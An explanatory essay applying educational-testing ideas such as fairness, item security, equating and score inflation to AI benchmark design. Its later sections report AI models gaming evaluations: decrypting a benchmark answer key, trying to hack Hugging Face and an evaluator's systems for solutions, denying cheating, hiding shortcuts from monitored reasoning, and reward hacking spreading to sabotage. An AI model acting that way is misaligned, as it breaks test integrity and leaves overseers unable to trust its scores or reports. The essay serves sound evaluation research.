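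One form of fairness matters to all of these people. Under a 1968 definition described in Zieky's chapter in Dorans and Cook, a test is fair if it neither overpredicts nor underpredicts later performance for any group. Two companies' models might both refuse 90% of harmful requests on a benchmark, while one of them gives harmful help twice as often in everyday use. The benchmark would then overstate the safety of that company's model, even if no item showed DIF. This is hard to check. Shapiro and colleagues noted that employers can observe only the people they hired, so they never learn how rejected applicants would have done. AI developers likewise have no record of public use for models they withheld. They do have records for the models they released, and could share rates of confirmed misuse with an outside body that compares them with test scores.

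### The same set-up for every model?

Evaluators have to decide whether to give every model the same prompts, tools and computing budget or adapt the set-up to each one. This choice can change which model looks more capable. Suppose model A passes 40% of hacking tasks with a common set-up and 45% with one designed for it, while model B passes 25% and 50%. Model A leads by 15 percentage points with the common set-up but trails by 5 when each model uses its own.

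Testing models under identical conditions makes it easier to tell what caused a difference in their scores. If each developer tunes the set-up for its own model, the scores also reflect how many engineers it assigned to tuning, and a developer that wants a low score on a dangerous capability can stop tuning early. A common set-up is also cheaper and easier for outsiders to repeat.

But identical conditions can be unfair, as when a blind candidate is given the same printed exam paper as everyone else. If model B fails because it was trained to use tools through a different format, the common set-up is measuring familiarity with the format. It also gives a poor estimate of the danger, since an attacker would use whatever works best with model B.

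The distinction between accommodations and modifications resolves part of this. If the construct is hacking skill, translating the tools into a format that model B handles well doesn't change it, but telling the model where the software flaw is would change it if finding flaws is part of that skill. Some cases are less clear, such as a program that breaks each task into steps, because planning may be part of the skill. Evaluators can test a form of help by giving it to every model. If only model B's score rises, the help probably removed a barrier particular to model B, whereas a similar rise in all the scores probably means it made the test easier. This check can mislead, because a weak planner might gain more than a strong one from help that does the planning for it.

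The right set-up also depends on the claim. For a safety decision about one model, evaluators should use the set-up that suits it best, because they need to know what a skilled user could get it to do. For a ranking, they could publish results from both a common set-up and tailored ones, with the same limit on the time and money spent tailoring to each model. Equal effort is a fairer standard than identical prompts, although evaluators will still find a familiar model easier to tune than a new one.

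### Testing in more than one language

The US Army's tests in the First World War are an early example of the danger of comparing scores across languages. By the end of 1918 the Army had tested more than 1.7 million men. Recruits who could read English took a test called Alpha, and the rest took Beta, in which examiners gave instructions in pantomime and the tasks included judging incomplete pictures, such as a table with a missing leg. The tests measured different things, so nobody could fairly compare the scores. Dorans and Cook recount that in 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham nevertheless put results from both on a combined scale and concluded that several ethnic groups were inherently less intelligent than northern Europeans.

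Translating a single test avoids Beta's most obvious fault, but a translated question can still be easier or harder than the original, or mean something different. A polite phrase may become blunt, or a slang term for a drug may have no equivalent. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* found that the difficulty of benchmark items agreed only moderately across languages.

AI evaluators have an advantage over school examiners because they can give both language versions of a test to the same model. Schools usually give each version to different pupils, so they cannot easily separate a bad translation from a difference between the groups. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English and 70% in Kiswahili. The 20-point gap cannot come from testing a different model, but it could still have at least three causes: the model is less likely to refuse the same request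 in Kiswahili, the translation changed the requests, or the grader misread the Kiswahili answers.

Evaluators can investigate these separately. Bilingual reviewers can compare the two versions of each request without seeing any results. Native speakers can mark a sample of answers in both languages to check the AI judge. DIF analysis can then find requests that many models handle unusually badly compared with the rest of the Kiswahili test, which would point to faults in particular translations. It would not reveal a translator who softened every request, or a judge that was too lenient throughout, so the human checks have to come first.

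National AI institutes that test a model together have a further problem, because content that is offensive or harmful in one country may not be in another. Zieky notes that fairness guidelines written for the United States need revision elsewhere, since what offends people in Pakistan may not offend people in Japan. Similarly, an institute may want to test for insults aimed at a local minority, or for advice illegal only in its own country. Replacing a shared item with a local one can make the test more relevant to that country's users, but it is a modification, and the scores are no longer directly comparable.

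A joint exercise could handle this with a common core of translated requests and a separate set written in each country. The institutes would compare languages using only the core and report each local set separately. They would also have to agree on the model version, its settings and the marking rules in advance. Otherwise, a gap between the Japanese and French results might arise because the two institutes tested different model versions or gave their judges different instructions.

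## Can test questions be kept secret from an AI model?

When several institutes share a core of test items, the items can leak from any of them. A pupil who has seen the questions in advance can score well without knowing the subject. For AI models the equivalent is *contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. A model that can search the web may also find answers during the test.

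Contamination is more harmful in tests of refusal and other safe behaviour than in tests of dangerous capabilities. In a capability test, leaked answers inflate the model's score, which mainly makes the developer too cautious. But if a model has learned to refuse the specific requests in a safety benchmark, it will look more cautious than it is and may still comply with similar requests from the public.

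### How testing programmes protect their questions

NCME's *Position Statement on Test Security*, adopted in 2019, asks testing programmes to prevent, detect and resolve breaches. Prevention mostly means controlling who sees the questions. Programmes keep the questions in a secure *item bank*, from which they assemble each test. NCME's *Testing and Data Integrity in the Administration of Statewide Student Assessment Programs* (2012) advises schools to lock up test booklets, record who handles them and test everyone within a short period. It also advises against letting teachers test their own pupils, which is roughly what an AI laboratory does when it tests its own model.

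Programmes also limit how often they use each question. Suppose an adaptive test draws 30 questions from a bank of 1,000. The average question appears in 3% of tests, but the software selects the most informative questions more often and might give a few of them to half of all candidates. The programme can cap every question at, say, 20% of tests, though this makes scores slightly less precise. Programmes that test many people on one day write *parallel forms* instead, which cover the same content with different questions.

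Parallel forms are rarely equally hard, so testers use *equating* to put the scores on the same scale. Suppose a licensing exam has 40 scored questions and a pass mark of 25. Spring candidates take form A and autumn candidates take form B. Both groups also answer the same 10 linking items, which don't count towards the score.

| | Spring, form A | Autumn, form B |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the 40 scored questions | 28 | 24 |
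| Average on the 10 linking items | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The autumn group did half a point worse on the 10 linking items, which corresponds to about two points on 40 questions. It should therefore have averaged about 26 on a form as hard as form A. It averaged 24, so form B is about two points harder, and its pass mark should be 23. Testing programmes apply the same reasoning with more complex formulas that also account for the spread of scores.

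Suppose the linking items leaked over the summer and the autumn group averaged 7.5 on them. It would look stronger than the spring group, with an expected average of 30. Form B would seem six points harder than form A, and the programme would set the pass mark at 19, four points too low. Even candidates who never saw the leaked items would find it easier to pass. AI evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing the two versions on stored copies of older models whose training ended before the items were written.

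After a test, analysts look for signs of copying. Suppose two candidates both got the same 20 multiple-choice questions wrong, and each question had four wrong options. If both chose among these at random, they would pick the same wrong answer about 5 times, so 18 matches would be suspicious. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so analysts use the other candidates' answers to estimate how many matches to expect. They also have to allow for the number of pairs they compare. Ten thousand candidates form about 50 million pairs, so a one-in-a-million coincidence would occur about 50 times.

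For this reason, NCME treats a statistical flag as grounds for investigation, not as proof. If the investigators find misconduct, the programme may cancel the score. The candidate should know the allegation and the evidence, and should be able to appeal. In a statement on the New York State Senate website, the sponsor of the state's testing laws describes adding a right to due process for students accused of cheating.

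Matching mistakes are weaker evidence of cheating between AI models than between human test takers, because models with similar training data often make the same mistakes independently. But evaluators have a full record of what the model did during the test, which exam investigators usually lack. Cancelling a score is also less serious for a model, since evaluators can correct the fault and test the same model again.

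### New York's 1979 disclosure law

Secrecy can also hide bad questions. In 1979, after lobbying by consumer and civil-rights groups, New York began requiring the makers of admissions tests to disclose the questions and answers after each test. *New York Test-Disclosure Law Illegal, Judge Rules* (Walsh, 1990) reports that no other state had such a law. Supporters argued that test-takers could learn from their mistakes and challenge answers that were wrong or biased.

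The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *Truth-in-Test Law Bodes and Ill Wind for SATs, ACTs*, added that students who could not afford coaching would be able to practise on real questions. He also rejected the industry's warnings about cost, citing internal ETS studies in which preparing questions accounted for only 5% of the SAT fee. The law did not require test makers to disclose the linking items in the ungraded sections, so they could still equate one form with the next.

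ETS and the College Board, which sponsors the SAT, had lobbied against New York's disclosure law but then adopted similar disclosure nationwide. The Association of American Medical Colleges went to court instead. It argued that it would need an expensive new test for every sitting and would eventually run out of usable questions. In January 1990 a federal judge ruled in its favour, finding that the disclosure rules conflicted with copyright law. *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law* (Walsh, 1990) reports that the College Board, ETS and other agencies sued that April for permission to offer some of their exams without disclosure.

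The evidence on the law's benefits was mixed. The reform group FairTest counted hundreds of challenges to ETS tests nationwide. About a dozen succeeded, and four led to rescoring. ETS's president told Walsh that the SAT and its preliminary version contained four errors between 1980 and 1985, and that about 6% of SAT candidates paid $10 to see their booklets. According to the College Board, most of those who asked were high scorers from affluent families, not the students Nader hoped to help. But these counts leave out any errors that test makers avoided because they expected outsiders to check their work.

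The current law, the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents*, is a compromise. In a year with seven or more regular SAT dates, the College Board has to disclose only four forms, and it must tell candidates in advance which dates those forms will come from. The medical colleges have to file only one form every four years. Test agencies must also keep a file of challenges to disclosed questions, with the agencies' replies, and show it to anyone who asks.

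### Contamination of coding benchmarks

AI researchers have usually published their benchmarks in full so that others can check and reuse them. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was never secret, because it consists of faults in open-source software that people had already fixed in public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

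GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the researchers considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a feature that the task description did not explicitly mention, but the model recalled it from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. The study shows that models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not estimate how much this raised their scores.

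OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Contamination was rarer there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But the pass rate of frontier models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests probably explain some of these passes, but lucky guesses or memory could explain others.

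### Private items, marker strings and fresh questions

The closest equivalent of a secure item bank is a private test set. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes reasoning puzzles for AI models but also keeps a private set, which it uses to test models itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the foundation's private-set scores alongside the results of Anthropic's own tests. SWE-Bench Pro divides its 1,865 tasks among public, held-out and commercial sets, according to the software company Tessl. If a benchmark's public and private sets are equally hard, a much higher score on the public set suggests that the model has seen the public tasks.

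A benchmark's publisher can also put a unique marker, called a *canary string*, in every file that contains test items. Developers can then search their training data for the marker and remove those files. This works only if they run the search and every copy keeps the marker, and a translation or a forum discussion of the questions probably won't keep it. OpenAI also recommends password protection, because it stops web crawlers from collecting the files.

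New questions avoid the problem for a while. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites LiveBench, a benchmark that draws on recent sources to limit contamination. But whether a question is new to a model depends on when the model's training data ends. Claude Opus 4.6, whose public training data ran to May 2025, scored 99.79% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and Anthropic was concerned that contamination had inflated the result. The difficulty of new questions is also unknown, so evaluators need equating to tell whether a lower score reflects a weaker model or a harder test.

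### One leak reaches every copy

A pupil who sees a leaked question may pass it to friends, but most other pupils will never hear of it. If a question enters an AI model's training data, however, every copy of that model has been exposed to it. Models from competing companies may have been exposed too, since developers collect much of their data from the same public websites. Evaluators can rarely undo this exposure, so they have to retire the question.

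Limits on how often to use a question also need a different basis for AI models. Each person who takes a test might repeat the questions to someone else, but a model normally retains nothing after the session. Asking it a question 1,000 times is therefore no riskier than asking it once, provided nobody keeps the records.

Outside evaluators usually reach a commercial model through the developer's own servers, as METR (2026) did when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer therefore receives every question, much as if a school received a copy of the exam paper each time a pupil sat it. The questions could end up in later training data even if nobody intended it. An evaluator can keep the answers private, but the developer could work out many of them from the questions.

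A contract can require the developer to delete the questions, though the evaluator has to trust the company to comply. Evaluators could run the model on their own computers, but the developer would have to hand over a valuable model that someone might steal. A secure facility under joint control might satisfy both sides, but it would be expensive. A cheaper precaution is to treat every question sent to a developer's servers as exposed and keep some unused questions for the most important decisions.

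### Looking for answers during the test

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that test whether a model can find obscure facts online, so evaluators can't cut off its web access. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores after an improved check found unintended solutions. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes how the model identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. Encrypting an answer key can stop a web crawler from reading it, but offers little protection if the model can work out how to decrypt it.

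The effect on the score was small. When several copies of the model worked together, the check flagged 11 problems. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, and the model still solved 8 of them, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged problems and still solved 5 when they were rerun. The flags cover unintended solutions of any kind, so we can't tell from them how often either model used the answer key.

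In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident (Fortune, 2026). It was using ExploitGym, a public benchmark, to test how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could hack without their usual guardrails. The models correctly inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, held the solutions. They then tried to hack Hugging Face to get them, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

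The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most systematic evidence that month. In its cyber evaluations, a model must follow stated rules while hacking a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action that breaks the rules or falls outside the task as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive. All five models analysed attempted to cheat. The rates, which The Decoder took from AISI's charts, ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs).

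Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, staff had accidentally set up a task that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

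These rates count attempts, and they are lower bounds because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some. They don't measure whether cheating inflated AISI's published scores. Staff read the transcripts behind those scores and, as far as they know, no model cheated successfully. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods, as well as ability, affect how often a model cheats.

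Successful cheating appears to be less common. In late 2025, Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's past test records for such cases. They found that models had used the internet to find solutions in at least 0.3% of records on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. On an internal test of known software flaws, at least 4.8% of records contained a false success, in which the model crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The models and tests differ from AISI's, so the figures don't show how many attempts succeed.

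Evaluators can't rely on a model to report its own cheating. When AISI asked, models did not consistently acknowledge cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not reliably reveal it either. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the action in 40%, according to The Decoder.

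Disconnecting a model from the internet would prevent some of this, but it could also make the test less realistic. For one set of cyber tests, AISI left internet access on because a real attacker would have it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, Anthropic instead blocked a list of websites, had another model review every transcript, and checked the flagged cases by hand. Evaluators could also give the model a saved copy of part of the web with the answers removed, though this would be less useful for tasks that depend on live websites.

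### Scoring a task after the model cheats

Evaluators who catch every instance of cheating still have to decide how to count it. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much that decision can matter. METR estimated the model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
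| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure but did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense in an exam, where examiners want to discourage it and can't assume that someone who cheated knew the answer. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the same rule could lead a developer to judge a model safe when it could have done the task without cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 8 of its 11 flagged BrowseComp problems without the leaked material, so counting all 11 as failures would have understated its ability.

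Counting every instance as a success can be just as misleading, because finding the answer to a virology question online takes a different skill from working it out. Evaluators should therefore remove the shortcut and rerun the task whenever they can. If they can't, they should report the score under each way of counting these instances and base the safety decision on the highest plausible score. They should also report the cheating separately, since a model that attacks its test environment may be dangerous whatever it scores.

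### Letting outsiders check secret questions

The case for outside review is stronger for AI benchmarks than it was for the SAT. ETS reported four errors in several years of SAT papers, while OpenAI's auditors found serious faults in about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. The comparison is rough, because candidates were checking their own exam papers and OpenAI paid experienced engineers to look for faults. Outsiders can do an audit like OpenAI's only if they can see the questions and the tests used to mark them.

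New York's compromise could work for ordinary coding or reasoning benchmarks. An evaluator with four equally difficult sets of 100 tasks could use one each year, publish it afterwards and write a replacement. Outsiders would find faults too late to correct that year's decisions, but the evaluator could use their findings to improve the remaining sets. The medical colleges' objection about cost would also apply. OpenAI considers privately written tasks resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

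An evaluator cannot publish some tests of weapons knowledge, because the questions or answers could help an attacker. Reviewers with suitable clearance could examine those questions and publish how many they found faulty, which topics the questions cover and whether the marking was sound. The evaluator could keep a file of challenges and replies, as New York requires, with the dangerous details removed. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the test file before the test, so reviewers could later confirm that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results.

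The independence of a confidential review depends on the terms of the agreement. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about the evaluation. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A better agreement would let the developer remove specific secrets from a report but give it no power over the reviewers' conclusions.

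## What happens to a score when the model is trained toward the test?

A test can become misleading even if its questions never leak. Teachers and AI developers can learn what kinds of questions it contains and prepare students or models for those, so scores rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. Testing specialists call this *score inflation*. Much of the evidence comes from American schools, where researchers could compare results on a test that carried rewards or penalties with results on one that did not.

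### A district that changed its test

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in an unnamed large, poor urban district. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test (Test C). It then switched to a similar one (Test B) and published each school's results. Scores are in grade equivalents, so 3.7 is average for a third-grader in spring and each 0.1 represents one month of schooling.

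In 1986, the last year of Test C, the typical school scored 4.25 in mathematics. The score fell to 3.7 when Test B replaced Test C, partly because Test B compared pupils with a more recent and stronger national sample. By 1990 the score was back up to 4.3, and the published results showed progress over three years. The researchers then gave Test C again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The typical school scored 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986.

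They also compared the scores of individual pupils who took Test B and one other test in 1990.

| Other test | How it differed from Test B | Mathematics score compared with Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of Test B | New questions, same design | Within one month |
| Test C | A multiple-choice test the district had stopped using | 7 months and 16 percentile points lower |
| Alternate test | Same content, but some questions were open-ended or had several right answers | 7 months and 15 percentile points lower |

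Pupils did about as well on the parallel form as on the real test, even though the parallel form didn't count. This suggests that lack of effort doesn't explain their lower scores on the alternate test, although recent practice may have helped them on the parallel form. The alternate test also had harder question types, so the researchers adjusted its scores using results from two other districts.

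Pupils could answer new questions of the same design on the parallel form, which is also evidence that they had not simply memorised Test B's questions. They did much worse when the design changed.

The results for reading were less consistent. Pupils' grade equivalents were the same on Tests B and C, though they scored three months lower on the alternate test. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, calls the evidence for score inflation "less than abundant" and objects that nobody can identify the district or its tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because districts saw the study as politically risky, and one district withdrew weeks before testing. This confidentiality makes their findings hard to check, so evidence from named states is important.

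### Kentucky and Texas

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a federal test given to samples of American pupils. It carries no rewards or penalties, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

Kentucky's state test carried rewards and penalties for schools. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject, the largest in reading and mathematics. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) examined how much of the improvement was real, and later RAND researchers cite it as having found score inflation. In January 1998, Education Week described a draft review that would have delayed teachers' bonuses by at least two years. The reviewers were "uncomfortable" attaching rewards and sanctions to the scores as things stood.

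Some of Kentucky's improvement was real. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that fourth-graders' NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, and that the gain held up after a researcher accounted for the pupils schools had excluded from the test.

The clearest figures come from Texas. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-grade reading scores in 1994 and 1998. On the state test, racial groups gained between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread). On NAEP, they gained only 0.13 to 0.15, similar to gains in the rest of the country.

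The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between black and white pupils' scores. It narrowed considerably on the state test, and state officials praised Texas for closing it, but it widened slightly on NAEP, the federal test.

Klein and colleagues did not know why the results differed, but they considered narrow preparation a plausible cause because Texas published its questions each year and the next year's test looked much the same. Low effort on NAEP would not explain the difference in gains if pupils tried about equally hard each time. In a separate sample of 20 schools, pupils' scores on the state mathematics test correlated at 0.81 with the state reading test, but at only 0.46 with another mathematics test. Scores on a good mathematics test should correlate more strongly with another mathematics test than with a reading test. But the schools were not representative, and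 the other mathematics test used written answers.

Score inflation is often smaller than in these cases. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite a study of 26 states from 2003 to 2005, in which gains on state tests exceeded NAEP gains by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. At that rate, the difference over four years would be 0.16. In Texas, the difference was about 0.18 for white pupils and up to 0.34 for others. Reardon and colleagues add that some of the difference may be legitimate, because a state test and NAEP can cover different material.

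### Teaching, reallocation and coaching

Teachers can raise scores by teaching the subject better. Pupils who learn to reason about fractions will do better on any sensible test of fractions, and that gain is legitimate.

*Reallocation* means moving time from untested material to tested material. Shepard, one of Koretz's co-authors, writes in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology) that when tests covered only simple skills, teachers did not spend time on more advanced ones. The pupils did improve at the simple skills, so their scores were misleading only as evidence about the whole subject.

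*Coaching* exploits features of the test itself. If a test always asks for the area of a shape drawn with its base at the bottom, a teacher can drill pupils on that orientation, and they may fail when the shape is turned on its side. This coaching raises their scores but hardly improves their knowledge of geometry.

AI developers can do the same things. One developer might improve a model's general ability to recognise harmful requests. Another might train it on the ten categories of harm in a popular benchmark and neglect other harms, or train it to refuse whenever a request has the short, blunt style of a benchmark question. All three methods would raise the score, but only the first would make the model much safer with requests unlike those in the benchmark.

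Two sayings describe the general problem. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more heavily institutions rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Both laws describe a tendency but not its size. In Texas mathematics, for example, fourth-graders gained more on the state test than on NAEP, but their NAEP gains were still larger than the national average.

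### Checking a gain with an audit test

An *audit test* measures the same construct as the main test, but nobody has prepared for it. NAEP served as one in Texas, and Klein and colleagues recommend that states run such checks periodically.

Suppose pupils gain 0.60 standard deviations on the test their school uses and 0.20 on an audit test. The difference is 0.40, two-thirds of the gain on the school's test. If each gain has a standard error of 0.05, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

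Part of the 0.40 gap may reflect real learning, because the audit test may omit something the school taught well. A comparison group helps separate this from inflation. If pupils in districts where neither test has consequences gain 0.10 more on the main test than on the audit test, differences between the tests probably explain about 0.10 of the gap. The remaining 0.30 is a better estimate of inflation.

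For AI models, the simplest audit compares scores on public items with scores on freshly written ones. This catches memorised items but can miss other problems. In Koretz's study, a parallel form with new questions of the same design showed almost no problem in a district where tests of a different design showed a gap of about seven months. An AI audit should therefore cover the same harms in a different format. If the benchmark consists of direct requests, the audit could spread each request over several messages or place it inside a longer office task.

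Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse more harmful requests. Its score rises from 70% to 95% on the public benchmark and from 65% to 72% on an audit test with a different format. The developer has made some progress, but 18 of the 25 points did not carry over. To see how scores on the two tests normally relate, evaluators could give both to models from before the benchmark existed, much as Koretz and colleagues used other districts.

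In dangerous-capability tests, the same problem appears as a misleading drop in the score. If a developer trains a model to forget dangerous virology, and the model's score drops by 30 points on the benchmark but only 5 on an audit test, most of the apparent loss of knowledge is specific to the benchmark's questions.

An audit test works only while developers don't use it to develop the model. If they train on it, it becomes another test the model is optimized for. The same happens more slowly if they repeatedly use it to choose between versions of a model, because they will tend to keep versions that happen to do well on its particular questions.

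### When the score is the training signal

A teacher influences test scores indirectly, through months of lessons, but a developer can use scores to train a model directly, by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, software marks each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the marking has a fault, training can produce and strengthen behaviour that exploits it, even though nobody meant to coach the model. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*. One example is a model tampering with a program's automatic checks.

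The effects can spread beyond the original task. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) gave a model knowledge of such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat on them and also began to cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage, including in the study's own code. After further safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well on chat-style tests. But those tests resembled the training, so passing them was not evidence that the model would behave well when writing code.

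### Choosing one variant out of many

Developers can also raise a score by testing many models and reporting the best result, without improving any of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The data covered about two million comparisons and 243 models.

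"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many model variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants and publishing the best added about 100 points to the score. The researchers also tested the effect with real submissions. Most of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

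In a safety test, a developer would be tempted to report the lowest score instead. Suppose ten variants of a model can each pass 30% of a certain kind of hacking task, and the developer gives each one a different set of 40 tasks. Each variant has about an 11% chance of scoring 20% or less, but the chance that at least one does is about 69%. A developer that released that variant and quoted its score would make it look much less capable than it is, without lying about any result.

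Developers have good reasons to compare variants, since some really are safer than others. As when they pick the best of several prompts, they should run the chosen variant on new tasks and report that score. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every variant's score, ban developers from withdrawing scores, and limit the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time.

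They also measured how much a company could gain by training on data from the site. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from similar conversations, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They regard this as a sign of overfitting, meaning improvement specific to the Arena. But the model may also have learned to give answers that people find more useful. ArenaHard resembles the training data too closely to distinguish between these explanations, and an audit test with other kinds of users and tasks would be more informative.

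### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google reported a case in which training appears to have damaged a safety measure. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts, and during one training run it accidentally applied that penalty to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage.

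| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer that only counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. The solutions, which served as an audit test, indicated that it was cheating more. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise, the number it took silently would have grown from about 11 to 46.

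Google also examined a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the process applying the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant there, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. Whether it also caused the rise in shortcuts is less clear, since models can learn these during ordinary training. The run was also small and did not produce a model that Google released. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its written reasoning had become less reliable but not useless.

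A school would create the same problem if it punished pupils for admitting in a survey that they had cheated. The survey would soon show less cheating, and the school would lose its best way to detect it.

### When training on a test helps

Developers can still train models on the problems their tests reveal. If a model gives users dangerous medical advice, the developer ought to train it to stop, and the model's score on a test of medical advice should then improve. Supporters of high-stakes school tests similarly argue that teaching to a test is desirable if it leads teachers to concentrate on broad areas of knowledge.

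How well training toward a test works depends on the test. Someone who practises for a driving test by driving in traffic becomes a better driver, because there is no easier way to pass. Tests are safest to train on when they cover everything they are meant to measure, present new problems each time and have marking that is hard to game. A programming test with thousands of varied tasks and thorough hidden checks comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Tests of honesty are further from meeting them, because a model can score well either by being honest or by hiding its dishonesty from the marker. Training may also teach a model to recognise the test.

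Klein and colleagues suggest that states use one set of tests for decisions about pupils and another for decisions about schools, to reduce the pressure on any single score. AI developers could keep one set of tests for training and another for release decisions. If scores on both rise by similar amounts, the training has probably improved the trait. If scores rise only on the training tests, the developer should treat the problem as unsolved.

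### How long does a result last?

Developers often keep changing a model after testing it. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint", a copy of the model saved shortly before development ended. The remaining changes may have been trivial, but readers have to trust the company about that.

Different changes threaten different conclusions, so a developer does not always need to repeat every test.

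| Change after testing | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Further training for a new purpose | The model may refuse less, or pick up new tendencies | Refusals and alignment |
| A new tool, such as a web browser | The model may carry out steps it could previously only describe | Dangerous capabilities that could use the tool |
| More computing time per task | The model may finish tasks on which it used to run out of time | Tasks it narrowly failed |
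| New standing instructions | Its behaviour may change even if its knowledge does not | Refusals and alignment |

Minor updates are unlikely to overturn a finding that a model cannot help with a weapon if evaluators removed its refusals, trained it on related tasks and gave it good tools before testing it. If the finding rests only on the model's refusal to help, a small amount of further training might overturn it. This difference is especially important for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot control what users train them to do.

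Safety frameworks recognise the need for retesting in general terms. Google DeepMind says its framework includes protocols to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". That wording covers changes after release, but it does not specify how large a change should trigger a new test, or whether an outsider could tell if the company had missed a test.

One workable rule is for the developer to give every updated version a short test and repeat the full evaluation if the score has moved by more than a set amount. The developer should measure the change from the last version it fully evaluated. Suppose it releases an update every month and repeats the full evaluation only when a dangerous-capability score rises by more than 5 points from the previous month. The score could rise by 3 points a month, or 36 points in a year, without triggering a full evaluation. If the developer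 instead compared each score with that of the last fully evaluated version, it would repeat the full evaluation in the second month, when the rise reached 6 points.

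## What if the model underperforms on purpose?

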